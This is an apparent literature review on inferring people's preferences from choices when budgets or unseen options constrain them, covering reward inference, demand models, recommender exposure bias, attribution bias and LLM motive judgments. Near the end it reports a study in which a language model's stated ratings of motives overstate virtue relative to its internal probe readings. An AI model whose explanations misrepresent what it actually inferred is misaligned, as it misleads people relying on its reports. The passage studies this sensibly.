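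Skalse and Abate's theorems show that large errors can't be ruled out, but not that they are common. The theorems also assume unlimited data and leave out environments with constraints, so they don't directly cover budgets. Errors about which options were open to a person raise separate problems. Still, Skalse and Abate's advice to be cautious with methods that infer preferences, and to check the learned rewards, seems right for a system that will act on what it infers.

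### Inferring wants and limits together

Some researchers try to infer a person's limits along with her wants, rather than assuming in advance how she plans. They usually start by treating mistakes as patterns to learn, whereas methods that assume near-optimal behaviour treat them as noise. *GRAIL* (2026) tested this approach on simulated agents that moved imperfectly towards one of several known goals. With six possible goals and 10% of the path visible, a method that imitated flawed demonstrations scored 0.42, against 0.31 for an older method called GRAQL, though the ranges of the two results overlapped.

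Evans and colleagues went further and inferred preferences, false beliefs and weakness of will at the same time. Their simulated people walk around a small grid looking for somewhere to eat. Some discount the future *hyperbolically*, dividing the value of something d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so such a person would rather take $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind on day 30.

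In one scenario, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. The program calculates how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience and random error are, given the route. If Beth's route also leads towards a noodle shop that has closed, another possible explanation is that she wanted noodles and didn't know about the closure.

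In one example, someone eats at the donut shop twice and at the café once. A model that leaves out temptation infers that she prefers donuts. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that she prefers the café, partly because she took the long way round on her one café visit, which makes little sense unless she was avoiding the donuts. The probability is higher if we assume beforehand that people seldom act at random.

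Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgements. When 120 people knew that the walker was well informed and had gone to the café before, they rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation. Other participants, who wrote their own explanations without this background, mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. The program ranked the same kinds of explanation highest. When the walker visited the donut shop twice and the café once, 54% of 50 people thought she preferred the café.

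That 54% is close to the program's 0.59, but with only 50 people it is hard to distinguish from an even split. It is better evidence that people don't just count visits than that they agree on what she wants. The comparison also can't show that either answer is correct, because the only standard was agreement with human judges. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to that standard.

The program also relies on a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. It treats what she would choose at a distance as her real preference, and the pull of a nearby donut as a bias. Someone could reasonably reply that she has a situational preference for donuts when she is close enough to smell them, and her route fits both descriptions.

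Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, inferred a different limit, which is how many steps ahead someone plans before acting. They treat this as a budget of thinking time. In the logit model, the chance of a mistake depends only on how much worse the mistaken option is, so the model can't explain someone who heads for her favourite exit from a maze when the way is easy to find but settles for another exit when it is hard. Jacob and colleagues instead assume that people run a planning procedure and stop when their thinking time is up. If each step builds on the one before, a single run of the procedure also shows what a person with any smaller budget would have done.

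They first tried this on five simulated agents that planned between 1 and 20 steps ahead in a maze with five exits. Their model predicted the next move correctly 44% of the time, against 20% for the logit model. It also recovered the thinking budgets almost perfectly, and Jacob and colleagues suggest that its remaining errors came from misjudging how much each exit was worth to the agents. Even though the agents followed exactly the procedure that the model assumed, their preferences were harder to recover than their thinking budgets.

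The gains were much smaller with real people. In a game where one player describes a colour and another has to pick it out, the method identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time when the researchers grouped players by skill, against 83.9% for the logit version. When the researchers grouped rounds by difficulty, the method did slightly worse than the logit version, at 82.7% against 83.5%. In chess it predicted about 44.2% of moves, at most about half a percentage point better than the closest competing method.

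The inferred budgets were more informative than those scores. They showed stronger chess players thinking further, as did players with more time on the clock. But the researchers didn't have to infer what the players wanted, because they assumed that everyone was trying to win. A travel assistant can't assume that all its users want the same flight. The researchers also learned how good each position was from about six million moves before estimating anyone's thinking time.

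## What goes wrong when a system ignores a budget or a missing option?

A system that ignores a budget counts every cheap purchase as a decision against something more expensive. Each purchase makes it more certain, and it can become almost sure of a taste that the person doesn't have. The same thing happens when it treats options that the person never noticed, or that a site never showed her, as ones she rejected. The traveller's ten bookings of a $120 seat, with a $260 direct flight on display, show how large the error can get.

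### How much ten cheap bookings prove

Suppose the system initially assigns a 50% probability that the traveller is thrifty and values the cheap flight 2 units of utility more than the direct one, and a 50% probability that she loves comfort and values the direct flight 2 units more. As in the earlier logit example, it assumes that a traveller who can afford both flights will book the one she prefers 88% of the time.

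Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of how probable each makes the observed choice. For a cheap booking, that ratio is 0.881/0.119, which is e² or about 7.4. One cheap booking moves the odds from even to 7.4 to 1 in favor of thrift, a probability of 88%. Ten cheap bookings multiply the odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million.

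If she had only $150 all along, she was certain to book the cheap flight whatever her taste, so the estimated probability that she is thrifty should stay at 50%.

A more careful system would allow for not knowing her budget. Say it gives a 30% chance, whatever her taste, that a lasting cap on her spending rules out the direct flight. The probability of n cheap bookings in a row is then

thrifty: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.881ⁿ

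comfort-loving: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.119ⁿ

and the belief in thrift is the first number divided by the sum of the two.

| Cheap bookings in a row | Belief in thrift if the system assumes she could afford both | Belief in thrift if it allows for a cap | Belief that there is a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 88% | 71% | 46% |
| 2 | 98% | 73% | 52% |
| 5 | 99.995% | 69% | 62% |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 62% | 75% |
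| 20 | over 99.9999% | 54% | 92% |

The first two cheap bookings raise the belief that the traveller is thrifty, but further ones lower it. The first two almost rule out a comfort lover with money to spend, who would book the cheap flight twice running only 1.4% of the time. That leaves a thrifty traveller who is free to choose and a capped traveller of either taste. The free one would take the direct flight about one time in eight, so she has only a 28% chance of making ten cheap bookings in a row, while a capped traveller is certain to make them. A longer run therefore makes a cap more likely, and under a cap the bookings carry no information about taste.

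The system's belief that the traveller is thrifty falls faster if a thrifty traveller would more often choose the more expensive option. If the utility gap were 5 units instead of 2, she would hardly ever do so, and the belief would only slip from 77% after two bookings to 76% after ten. But with a 30% chance of a cap, the belief can never exceed 1/1.3, or 77%. Even with a 5% chance of a cap and the original gap of 2, the belief peaks at 93% after three bookings and falls to 86% after ten.

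The cap also has to be lasting to cause this mistake, and a constraint that never lifts is the easiest to mistake for a value. If money were short on a random 30% of her trips, ten cheap bookings would give odds of about 6,000 to 1 for thrift. That conclusion would be justified, because she could have booked the direct flight on most of those trips.

### Car buyers who look too sensitive to price

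Economists often make the same mistake when they estimate demand. In a standard logit model of demand, a higher price lowers an option's utility but never removes the option. *Neither Consent nor Property* (2025) explains that when people don't buy because they can't afford to, the model counts this as high price sensitivity. The paper therefore treats budgets as a separate quantity and warns against reading the price coefficient as a measure of what people can afford.

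*Omitted budget constraint bias in discrete-choice demand models* (Pesendorfer, Schiraldi and Silva-Junior, 2023) gives a small example. Half the population has an income of 10, half has 4, and a product costs 5. The poorer half can't buy it and 80% of the richer half do, so 40% of the population buys it. The true price sensitivity is 4, but an analyst who ignores budgets attributes the low sales to price sensitivity and estimates it at 6.8. The analyst would then expect a 1% price rise to cut sales by 1.5%, when the true figure is 0.25%.

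In their second example, incomes are spread evenly, and the analyst again overestimates price sensitivity, at 5.9 instead of 4. This time, though, the analyst *under*estimates how far sales would fall after a price rise, because the model doesn't account for the people the rise would price out of the market. So ignoring budgets makes people look more averse to paying in both examples, but the sales forecasts can be wrong in either direction.

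Pesendorfer and colleagues then compared the two kinds of model on new-car sales in Belgium, France and Germany from 1990 to 1999. A household near the bottom of the income distribution could have afforded only about half the car models on sale, even if it spent a whole year's income. Leaving out the budget raised the estimated price sensitivity by 11% to 24%, depending on the country and on the assumed share of households that bought no new car.

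The estimates are imprecise, with standard errors larger than the gap between the two models, but the gap had the same sign in all six comparisons. The bias may well be bigger than estimated, since few households can spend a year's income on a car. An earlier study found that low-income consumers dislike high car prices more than richer ones do, and Pesendorfer and colleagues suggest that part of this difference may come from treating cars those consumers could not have bought as options.

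One response is to estimate people's budgets together with their tastes. Pachali, Kurz and Otter (2022), in *Omitted Budget Constraint Bias and Implications for Competitive Pricing*, found that a model that does this outperformed the standard one. More flexible price terms could imitate a budget in theory, but they did poorly with limited data.

### Robots with the wrong list of options

A person can also miss an option that she could easily afford. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she notices only its flashy wrapping. A cheaper packet with more peanuts is on the same shelf. A robot that assumes she compared the two will conclude that she likes flashy wrapping, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

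They call this *choice set misspecification*, meaning that the robot is wrong about what the person could have chosen. They sort such errors by how the robot's list of options overlaps with the person's, and by whether the option that is truly best for her was available to her. To measure the harm from these errors, they simulated people crossing four 20-by-20 grids in which some squares were covered in lava. The robot was given the value of reaching the far corner and had to infer how much the person minded lava and extra steps.

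In each trial, the simulated person took the best route on her own list. The robot then formed one belief using her true list and another using a wrong one. *Regret* is how much worse the robot does, measured by the person's real reward, when it acts on the second belief instead of the first. Negative regret means the wrong list helped.

| Class | The robot's list | Was the best option open to the person? | Mean regret |
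|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | All her options and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Some of her options and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | All her options and others | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Some of her options and others | No | 2.06 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so a wrong list often made no difference to what the robot did. The results for A1 and A2 mirror each other exactly because swapping the robot's list with the person's turns an A1 error into an A2 error. If the person would make the same choice from either list, any harm from the first error becomes an equal benefit from the second. Freedman and colleagues proved that the expected regret is therefore zero when both orderings are equally likely.

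That helps little with budgets. A shop that ignores budgets nearly always errs in the same direction, by overestimating what people could afford. And the comfort-loving traveller would choose differently from the two lists, since she would take the direct flight if she could afford it.

Her case belongs to class B2. The system's list includes everything she could book, plus the flight she would have liked best but couldn't book. If the traveller with $150 is thrifty, the same oversight belongs to A2 and does no harm, because the system becomes certain of something true. The system can't distinguish these two cases from the bookings.

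In the simulations, B2 errors tended to leave the robot less confident than it should have been. The traveller's system instead becomes overconfident, reaching near certainty when only 50% confidence is warranted. The difference comes from how few options she has. Someone with at least two options takes the better one, and the robot can see that she passed over a worse one. If the comfort-loving traveller had turned down a $60 overnight bus, for instance, the system would have had some evidence that she cares about more than price. But she can afford only one option, and it is the one she likes least on the system's list.

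That is when the robot's belief moves directly away from the truth. Freedman and colleagues found this in class B3, where mean regret was about nine times that of B2 and the worst-case regret reached 24.7. In one example, the person takes a long route through a lot of lava because her only other route is slightly worse. The robot's list contains shorter and safer routes, so it infers that she likes both lava and long walks. Their argument for why B2 avoids this error applies only when the person has more than one option, and the traveller has only one.

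Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards a large list, since this makes the harmless A2 more likely and B3 less so. *I Know What You Meant* (2020) recommends the opposite, proving that assuming people had few options is more cautious and gives better results in the worst case. The two recommendations address different questions, because the first relies on simulated lists drawn at random and the second guards against the worst case. For the traveller, the short list seems safer. A system that assumes she could afford only the cheap flight stays at 50%, but it never discovers whether she really is thrifty.

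A practical way to build a short list is to count only the things a person has chosen before. *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026) tested this on 1,000 simulated people and 100 options. Assuming that everyone had considered all 100 could bias the estimates significantly, while lists built from past choices could avoid the bias under certain conditions. The traveller has chosen only one kind of flight, so with this method we could infer nothing from her bookings about how much she values comfort, which is correct if her spending is capped.

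Inattention can also make shoppers look more concerned with price than they are. In *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (2019), estimated price responses shrank for almost all the brands studied once the model allowed that some shoppers hadn't considered every brand. Even imperfect corrections of this kind can be worth making. In the experiments in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), the inferred rewards consistently became more accurate as the model of the person got closer to their real behaviour, although small errors in such a model can in theory make the inferred rewards badly wrong.

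### When the options depend on the person's tastes

People with different tastes often see different options, so a missing option may be related to what the person likes, unlike in the cases so far. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) calls the resulting bias *choice set confounding*. It can mislead even an observer who knows exactly which options everyone had.

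Their example concerns people choosing a pet. Scaled up to 1,600 people, it has 400 cat people, who pick a dog a quarter of the time, and 1,200 dog people, who pick a dog three quarters of the time. Adding fish to the options doesn't change how much anyone likes dogs. But three quarters of the cat people see only cats and dogs, while three quarters of the dog people also see fish.

| Options | Cat people | Dog people | Dogs chosen |
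|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, dog | 300 | 300 | 300 of 600 (50%) |
| Cat, dog, fish | 100 | 900 | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |

Across the whole population, 62.5% of people would pick a dog from either set of options. But an observer who can't tell cat people from dog people would wrongly conclude that having a fish in the shop makes dogs more attractive.

Tomlinson and colleagues found a similar pattern in surveys of how San Franciscans travel. Among 1,661 commuters whose options were driving alone, sharing a car or taking public transport, 72% drove alone. Among 829 who could also cycle, 83% drove alone. Other researchers had used these surveys to study how one option can change the appeal of another, but Tomlinson and colleagues think it more likely that the two groups differed to begin with. The researchers who prepared the data had inferred each person's options from their circumstances. They listed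 driving only for people with a licence and a car in the household, and walking only for trips of up to four miles.

To test this, they checked whether models fit better when options could affect each other's appeal. Without personal characteristics in the models, the fit improved by a wide margin. Once those were included, the improvement was no longer statistically significant for commuting (p = 0.08) or shopping trips (p = 0.36). The commuting result is close enough to the usual threshold that some real effect may remain, but most of the apparent effect had disappeared.

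Expedia tends to show people hotels that already suit them in location and quality, so price is the main thing left to decide on, and they pick the cheapest. A model trained on those bookings overestimates how much they care about price and underestimates how much they care about quality.

Tomlinson and colleagues corrected for this with *inverse probability weighting*, which counts a choice more heavily the less likely that person was to see those options. In the pet example, a cat person had a 3/4 chance of seeing only cats and dogs, so each choice a cat person made from that pair gets a weight of 4/3. A dog person had a 1/4 chance, so each of their choices gets a weight of 4. The 300 cat people now count as 400 and the 300 dog people as 1,200, as in the full population. The 75 dogs chosen by cat people count as 100 and the 225 chosen by dog people count as 900, so dogs receive 1,000 of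 the 1,600 weighted choices, or 62.5%.

When the researchers weighted the Expedia bookings in this way, the apparent dislike of high prices fell sharply in all four models they tried. Nobody can check whether the new figures are right, because there was no record of what the same people would have booked from a random list of hotels. The weights were also rough, because there are so many possible hotel lists that the researchers had to estimate probabilities from each list's average features. In simulations, where the right answer was known, weighting did help the simpler models predict choices from random lists.

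The method needs two assumptions. First, the recorded facts about a person must capture everything that links her tastes to the options she gets. This is plausible if a recommender chose the options and the analyst has the recommender's data, but much less so if she found the options by browsing. Second, everyone must have had some chance of getting every set of options.

A firm budget breaks the second assumption. A traveller who always has $150 has no chance of facing two affordable flights, so her weight would be one divided by zero, which is undefined. An analyst could still weight her bookings by the flights the site displayed. The result would describe what she would book from a random page of flights on her present budget. That is useful to an airline, but it doesn't separate her thrift from her lack of money.

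### When the recommender chooses the options

Recommenders create this kind of bias in normal use because they pick items based on what they have inferred about the user. This is usually called *exposure bias*. Earlier recommendations affect what people choose, and so affect the data used to make later ones. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) describes the error as conflating exposure with taste, and also corrects for it with inverse probability weights.

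Krause, Deriyeva and colleagues (2024), in *The Relevance of Item-Co-Exposure For Exposure Bias Mitigation*, measured exposure bias with human participants. Each participant made 40 choices, picking one of four educational courses each time. The researchers showed five of the courses about three times as often as they otherwise would have. Ordinary recommenders trained on these choices ranked those courses up to 17 places too high in a list of 50. Showing a course beside unpopular or popular alternatives also shifted its rank by 8 to 10 places. The researchers picked the amount of overexposure arbitrarily, so these figures don't show how large the bias is on real sites.

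Recommenders that also used the courses people had seen but not chosen showed almost no bias from overexposure. They removed the bias from competing courses only when they treated each choice as a comparison among the four courses on the screen. Krause and Oosterhuis (2025) explain in *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* that such models can distinguish an item someone chose because she liked it from one she chose because it was the best available.

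But "available" here means displayed. Krause and colleagues' participants could pick any course on the screen, whereas the traveller could not afford every flight she was shown. A site that logs its displays would record that she saw the direct flight and passed it over ten times. A choice model would treat these as ten rejections, which is the calculation that produced odds of 485 million to one. Logging displays is still the right remedy for exposure bias, but it can make the error about her taste worse when the site doesn't know her budget.

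If a site kept no record of what it displayed, it has to guess what people saw. *Debiasing Sequential Recommendation with Time-aware Inverse Propensity Scoring* (2026) assumes that a user probably also saw popular items and items similar to those she chose. Its method uses these items both to estimate exposure and as examples of things she didn't want. If they included a popular direct flight she had never seen, the system could treat it as evidence that she cares less about comfort.

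Krause and Oosterhuis add that the size of the error depends on the assumed form of the noise in people's choices. In their example, two items differ in utility by 2, and two choice models both give the better item an 88.1% chance of being chosen. When a third item with utility between theirs is added, the logit model gives the worst item a 9.0% chance and the other model 5.3%. Their method learns the form of the noise from the data. In simulations it inferred preferences reliably whichever model had generated the choices, but it still takes the list of options as given.

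These errors reinforce themselves over time. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which what the system shows affects what people do, what they do becomes training data, and the new data changes what the system shows. Suppose the booking site now rates the traveller as almost certainly thrifty and stops showing her direct flights. Then she gets the job with the $400 allowance. She is no longer limited to $150, but she books another cheap flight because the site shows her nothing else, and the site counts this as an eleventh piece of evidence that she is thrifty.

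The same paper recommends showing more varied items when the system is uncertain what a user wants, since this improves what it learns. This doesn't help the traveller, because the system calculates that there is almost no chance she would want the direct flight, and so has no reason to show it. A system that had allowed for a 30% chance of a cap would be at 62%, and would still have good reason to show her the direct flight now and then.

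Choices from one set of options generally don't determine what people would choose from a set missing from the data, so *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) estimates a lower and an upper bound instead of a single answer. If the traveller has only booked with $150 in hand, and the system assumes nothing further about her tastes, the bounds on her chance of booking the direct flight with $400 are 0% and 100%.

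## Do people and language models blame character when circumstances explain behaviour?

A recommender that overlooks a shopper's budget usually has no record of it. People make a similar mistake even when they know about the constraint, though psychologists disagree about how often it is a mistake. Researchers have begun to test how language models explain behaviour, mostly that of characters in short stories.

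### Readers who knew the essay was assigned

In *The Attribution of Attitudes*, Jones and Harris (1967) asked 51 psychology students to read a 200-word essay on Fidel Castro's Cuba and judge what its writer really thought. They presented the essay as another student's exam answer and showed the exam question with it. Some readers saw a question that required the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, others saw one that required him to criticise it, and the rest saw one that let him choose. When the question assigned a side, the essay always took it.

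Each reader then responded to ten statements about Cuba as they thought the writer would. Scores could run from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him), and the readers' own views averaged 32. In a second experiment, the essay was instead an opening statement for a college debate, where people often argue for positions they don't hold.

| | Exam, for Castro | Exam, against Castro | Debate, for Castro | Debate, against Castro |
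|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.62 | 17.38 | 57.67 | 22.89 |
| Writer had no choice | 44.10 | 22.87 | 41.33 | 23.74 |

Assigned essays for and against Castro received scores that differed by 21 points in the exam version and 18 in the debate version, about half the gap for freely chosen essays. The scores would have been the same if readers had treated the assigned essays as no evidence of the writer's views, so readers corrected for the assignment only about halfway.

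The averages don't show how much readers disagreed about the assigned pro-Castro essay. In the exam version, scores in that group had more than eight times the variance of those in any other group. Some readers seem to have judged the writer's views by the essay, and others to have dismissed it because the writer had been told which side to take.

Readers of the assigned pro-Castro debate speech rated the writer's freedom at only 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. This suggests that they hadn't missed the instructions or thought the writer could have refused, two explanations Jones and Harris considered. Having some readers write an assigned speech themselves beforehand had no consistent effect on the scores.

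In a third experiment, Jones and Harris played recorded speeches for or against racial segregation. People still attributed very different views to speakers who had been told to take opposite sides, even though the listeners had heard the speaker receive a list of ready-made arguments. This suggests that people were not judging the earlier essays simply by arguments that only a believer would think of.

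Psychologists call this pattern *correspondence bias*, the tendency to infer that a person's character or attitudes match their behaviour even when the situation explains it. The better-known term *fundamental attribution error* includes an explanation for the bias, that people generally underestimate how strongly situations affect behaviour.

*Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022) summarises several other explanations. One is that people judge character automatically and then adjust too little for the situation, because adjusting takes effort. Gilbert and Malone added three more in 1995. Observers may not know about the situation, may have unrealistic expectations of how people behave in it, or may misread the behaviour itself. The first of these three applies to a booking site that doesn't know a traveller's budget, but not to Jones and Harris's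 readers, who knew about the assignment.

### When the inference is reasonable

Whether the readers made an error depends on how strongly an instruction determines what people write. Suppose 30% of students support Castro, and an instructor tells one student to write an essay supporting him. If every student would comply, the essay gives no evidence of the writer's views, and the probability that the writer supports Castro stays at 30%. But if all the supporters would comply and only 70% of the opponents would, the probability rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), or 38%, and a reader would be right to raise her estimate that far.

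That is the argument of Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The “Fundamental Attribution Error” is rational in an uncertain world*. They point out that when a researcher asked students to write in support of a controversial school policy, fewer than 70% complied. In their model, the probability that someone acts in a certain way is

1 / (1 + exp(−(s + d)))

where d is the strength of her disposition to act that way and s is the pressure of the situation. Both can be negative. If 73% of museum visitors would donate with nobody watching, a typical visitor has d = 1. If 92% donate under the eye of a member of staff, being watched adds s = 1.5.

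An observer can use the model in reverse to infer disposition from behaviour. In a museum where half the visitors would donate without pressure, the observer starts with an estimate of 0 for a visitor's generosity. Walker and colleagues calculate that a donation should raise the estimate to 0.39 if nobody pressed her to give, but only to 0.08 if a member of staff pressed her hard. If she donated after saying that she was broke and had to choose between giving and eating lunch, the estimate should rise to 0.75.

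They then applied the model to the Castro essays, assuming that most students opposed Castro and that a neutral student would argue the assigned side 88% of the time when instructed to. The model reproduced the pattern in the readers' scores. Walker and colleagues chose these numbers themselves, although they report that any reasonable choice gives the same general pattern. The fit therefore shows only that the readers could have been reasoning well.

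Better evidence comes from a 1995 experiment by Morris and Larrick, which Walker and colleagues describe. Morris and Larrick repeated the Castro study and also asked readers to estimate, for example, how likely an opponent of Castro would be to write a supportive essay if forced to. The readers' conclusions about the writer were consistent with their estimates.

A reader who reasons consistently will still reach a wrong answer if they underestimate how strongly instructions influence people, which is one of the problems Gilbert and Malone describe. Another result from Jones and Harris suggests that readers did underestimate this. Some debaters told to criticise Castro wrote a balanced speech instead. Readers rated them at about 40, no more favourable to Castro than debaters who had obeyed an instruction to defend him. Readers who thought the instructions strongly influenced the debaters should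 have seen disobeying them as better evidence of a writer's views than obeying them.

The argument from uncertainty also has little force when an observer knows that a constraint is absolute, as the traveller's $150 limit was.

There is also evidence that people sometimes attribute too much to circumstances. In a 1982 study by Quattrone, readers knew that an essay's writer held the view it expressed on legalising marijuana. Walker and colleagues explain that the readers still tended to infer that the experimental situation had influenced the writer. People who simply neglected situations wouldn't do this. The model predicts it because it treats situation and disposition alike. Seeing an act raises the estimate of whichever one is unknown, unless the known one made the act certain.

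The evidence is weaker for a related claim, the *actor-observer asymmetry*, which is the idea that people explain their own behaviour by circumstances and other people's by character. In 2006, Bertram Malle combined the results of 173 published studies and found that the average difference was between −0.02 and 0.10 standard deviations, which is close to zero. The asymmetry appeared for negative events but reversed for positive ones. This doesn't undermine the Castro result, which concerns only how people judge others.

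### People also count costs and missing options

In other experiments, people take circumstances into account quite well. Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues proposed in 2016 that even young children assume that others choose whatever gives them the most reward for the least effort or expense. They call this assumption the *naive utility calculus*. It implies that giving up a lot for something is good evidence of wanting it, as when the museum visitor gives up her lunch to donate. Passing up something that demands a lot is ambiguous, because the traveller who books the cheap seat may not want a better one or may find it too expensive.

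How much a choice reveals about a person's preferences also depends on the options she passed over. Jern, Lucas and Kemp, in a 2017 paper, use the term *inverse decision-making* for how people infer preferences from choices with something like the logit model. Suppose β = 1 and someone either likes a certain sweet 2 units more than every other or likes them all equally. If that sweet is the only one on offer, her taking it is no evidence that she especially likes it. If she picks it over one other sweet, the odds that she especially likes it rise by a factor of 1.8, and if she picks it over four others, by a factor of 3.2.

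In one of their experiments, participants ranked 47 of other people's choices by how strongly each suggested a liking for a particular item. The rankings agreed with the predictions of the inverse decision-making model. So people can do more than count how often someone chose a thing, as Evans and colleagues' participants also did when they judged visits to a donut shop.

These participants could see what each person had given up, which makes the task much easier than judging a stranger in a supermarket, whose budget they wouldn't know.

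### Early tests of language models

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 language models, all now outdated, for 30 biases, including the fundamental attribution error. Each test for this error described a controversial action in a management setting, once with the model as the person who did it and once as an observer. The model used a seven-point scale to choose between character and circumstances as the explanation. A score of 1 meant that it blamed circumstances for its own action and character for someone else's, and −1 meant the reverse. GPT-4o scored 0.18 on this bias, compared with 0.48 for being swayed by how a question is framed.

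This test measures the actor-observer asymmetry, for which Malle found little evidence in people. A model that blamed character every time, as both actor and observer, would score 0 and appear unbiased. The test therefore can't show whether GPT-4o gave too much weight to character when it judged other people.

A later benchmark, *MOTIVEBENCH* (Yong, Lian and colleagues, 2025), comes somewhat closer to shopping because a quarter of its 600 multiple-choice questions are based on Amazon reviews. The questions ask what characters in 200 scenarios want or would do. GPT-4o scored highest of 29 models, with 80.9% overall and 92.2% on the Amazon questions. Asking it to reason step by step lowered its overall score to 76.3%. Yong and colleagues concluded that models tend to overestimate how rational and idealistic people are.

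Even the Amazon questions are much easier than inferring motives from purchases, because Yong and colleagues selected reviews in which buyers mentioned needs from their own lives, such as wanting a phone to keep in touch with family. A purchase record would contain only the phone and its price. The answers marked correct were the ones people agreed on, so a high score shows that a model judges motives as people do, including where people are wrong.

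### Models that see more virtue than people do

Two 2026 papers compared how models and people judge a whistleblower's motives. In the first, *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a story in which a doctor learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services he never provided. The doctor either says nothing or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Wu and Dreher gave the story to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared the answers with existing data from two groups of people, one of 125 and one of 742. Both the models and the people rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales. The table shows how average ratings changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet, using the version of the story that the smaller group read.

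| Rating | Change among people | Range of changes across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Good moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acted from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanted to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −3.07 to −0.31 |
| Wanted to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

Both people and the models rated the doctor's character higher if he reported the fraud than if he kept quiet. But people didn't think a doctor who reported it wanted to help others any more than one who kept quiet, and they suspected him more of wanting to hurt his colleague. The models rated him as much more helpful and generally less hostile than the doctor who kept quiet. A researcher who compared only the judgments of his character could miss this difference.

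Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, found a similar pattern in newer models, including four versions of Claude and Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google. They also used a parallel story about an insurance employee and asked for free-text explanations. Depending on what the employee did, between 8.5% and 16.3% of people mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues, compared with at most 1% of Gemma's answers. Adding a sentence that gave him a grudge raised Gemma's share to between 55% and 93%. With an irrelevant sentence of the same length, about moving an armchair, it stayed at 7% or less.

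So Gemma could readily attribute a hostile motive once the story supplied a reason for one. If the same holds for constraints, a note that a user's rent is due could change how a model explains her choice of a cheap hotel. But Wu and Shi didn't test constraints such as a shortage of money, which limit what someone can do rather than supply a motive, as a grudge does.

They also examined whether Gemma's ratings matched its internal activity. They trained *linear probes*, simple formulas that detect a pattern in a model's internal numbers, on 70 everyday events. Each event had four versions that differed only in the stated motive. They put the probe readings and the ratings on the same scale, where 1 was the level for texts that stated a motive and 0 was the level for texts that stated its opposite.

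When the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic, the probe for hostility read 0.10 and the model's rating was −0.02, a difference small enough to be chance. But for duty the probe read 0.69 and the rating was 1.18, and for concern for others the probe read 0.05 and the rating was 0.79. Gemma apparently formed little impression of hostility in the first place, but its ratings showed more virtue than the probes detected.

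The probes may have missed other ways the model represents motives, and Wu and Shi could examine only this one small model internally. Still, the gap is a reason not to take a model's explanation of someone's motives as a reliable account of what it inferred. The results show that models are more charitable than people, but not which of them is right, because a made-up doctor has no true motive.

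### A story is not a purchase log

The doctor was free to report the fraud or keep quiet, and none of the four motives on the rating scales was a constraint. A model could therefore judge him too charitably and still be good at recognising a tight budget. But because thrift is a respectable trait, a model that tends to see virtue might instead describe a traveller who can afford only cheap flights as prudent, though none of these papers tested that.

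A story also usually includes the facts needed to explain what its characters do, whereas a purchase log leaves most of them out. Inferring preferences from such a log is like judging the essays in Jones and Harris's study without seeing the exam question. Readers could not have told an assigned essay from a freely chosen one, so even an unbiased reader would have overestimated how much some of the writers admired Castro.

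## Are preferences stable, and can a lasting constraint become one?

When we ask whether the traveller made ten cheap bookings out of thrift or because of her $150 budget, we assume that her preferences are stable and that the budget hasn't changed them. Many economists make the first assumption, though psychologists have collected evidence against it. The second is wrong if people come to want what they can get.

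### The case for treating tastes as fixed

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain differences in behaviour by prices and incomes. They read the proverb in their title, that there is no arguing about tastes, as saying that tastes are like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On this view, if two people buy different things, the economist should keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes, whereas the usual reading of the proverb lets the explanation stop at a difference in taste.

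The obvious objection to stable preferences is that people acquire tastes. Someone who listens to a lot of good music tends to want more of it. Stigler and Becker reply that she wants musical appreciation, which she produces from her time and the skill she has built up by listening. As her skill grows, she needs less time to produce the same appreciation, so she chooses to consume more of it, with the same tastes as before. They run the argument in reverse for heroin. Past use makes euphoria harder to produce, so a user may take more of the drug while getting less euphoria from it.

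They explain habit by the cost of making decisions. Comparing prices takes effort, so a sensible buyer does it now and then and repeats her last choice in between. In their model, the best number of purchases per search is roughly

r = √(2C / (δp))

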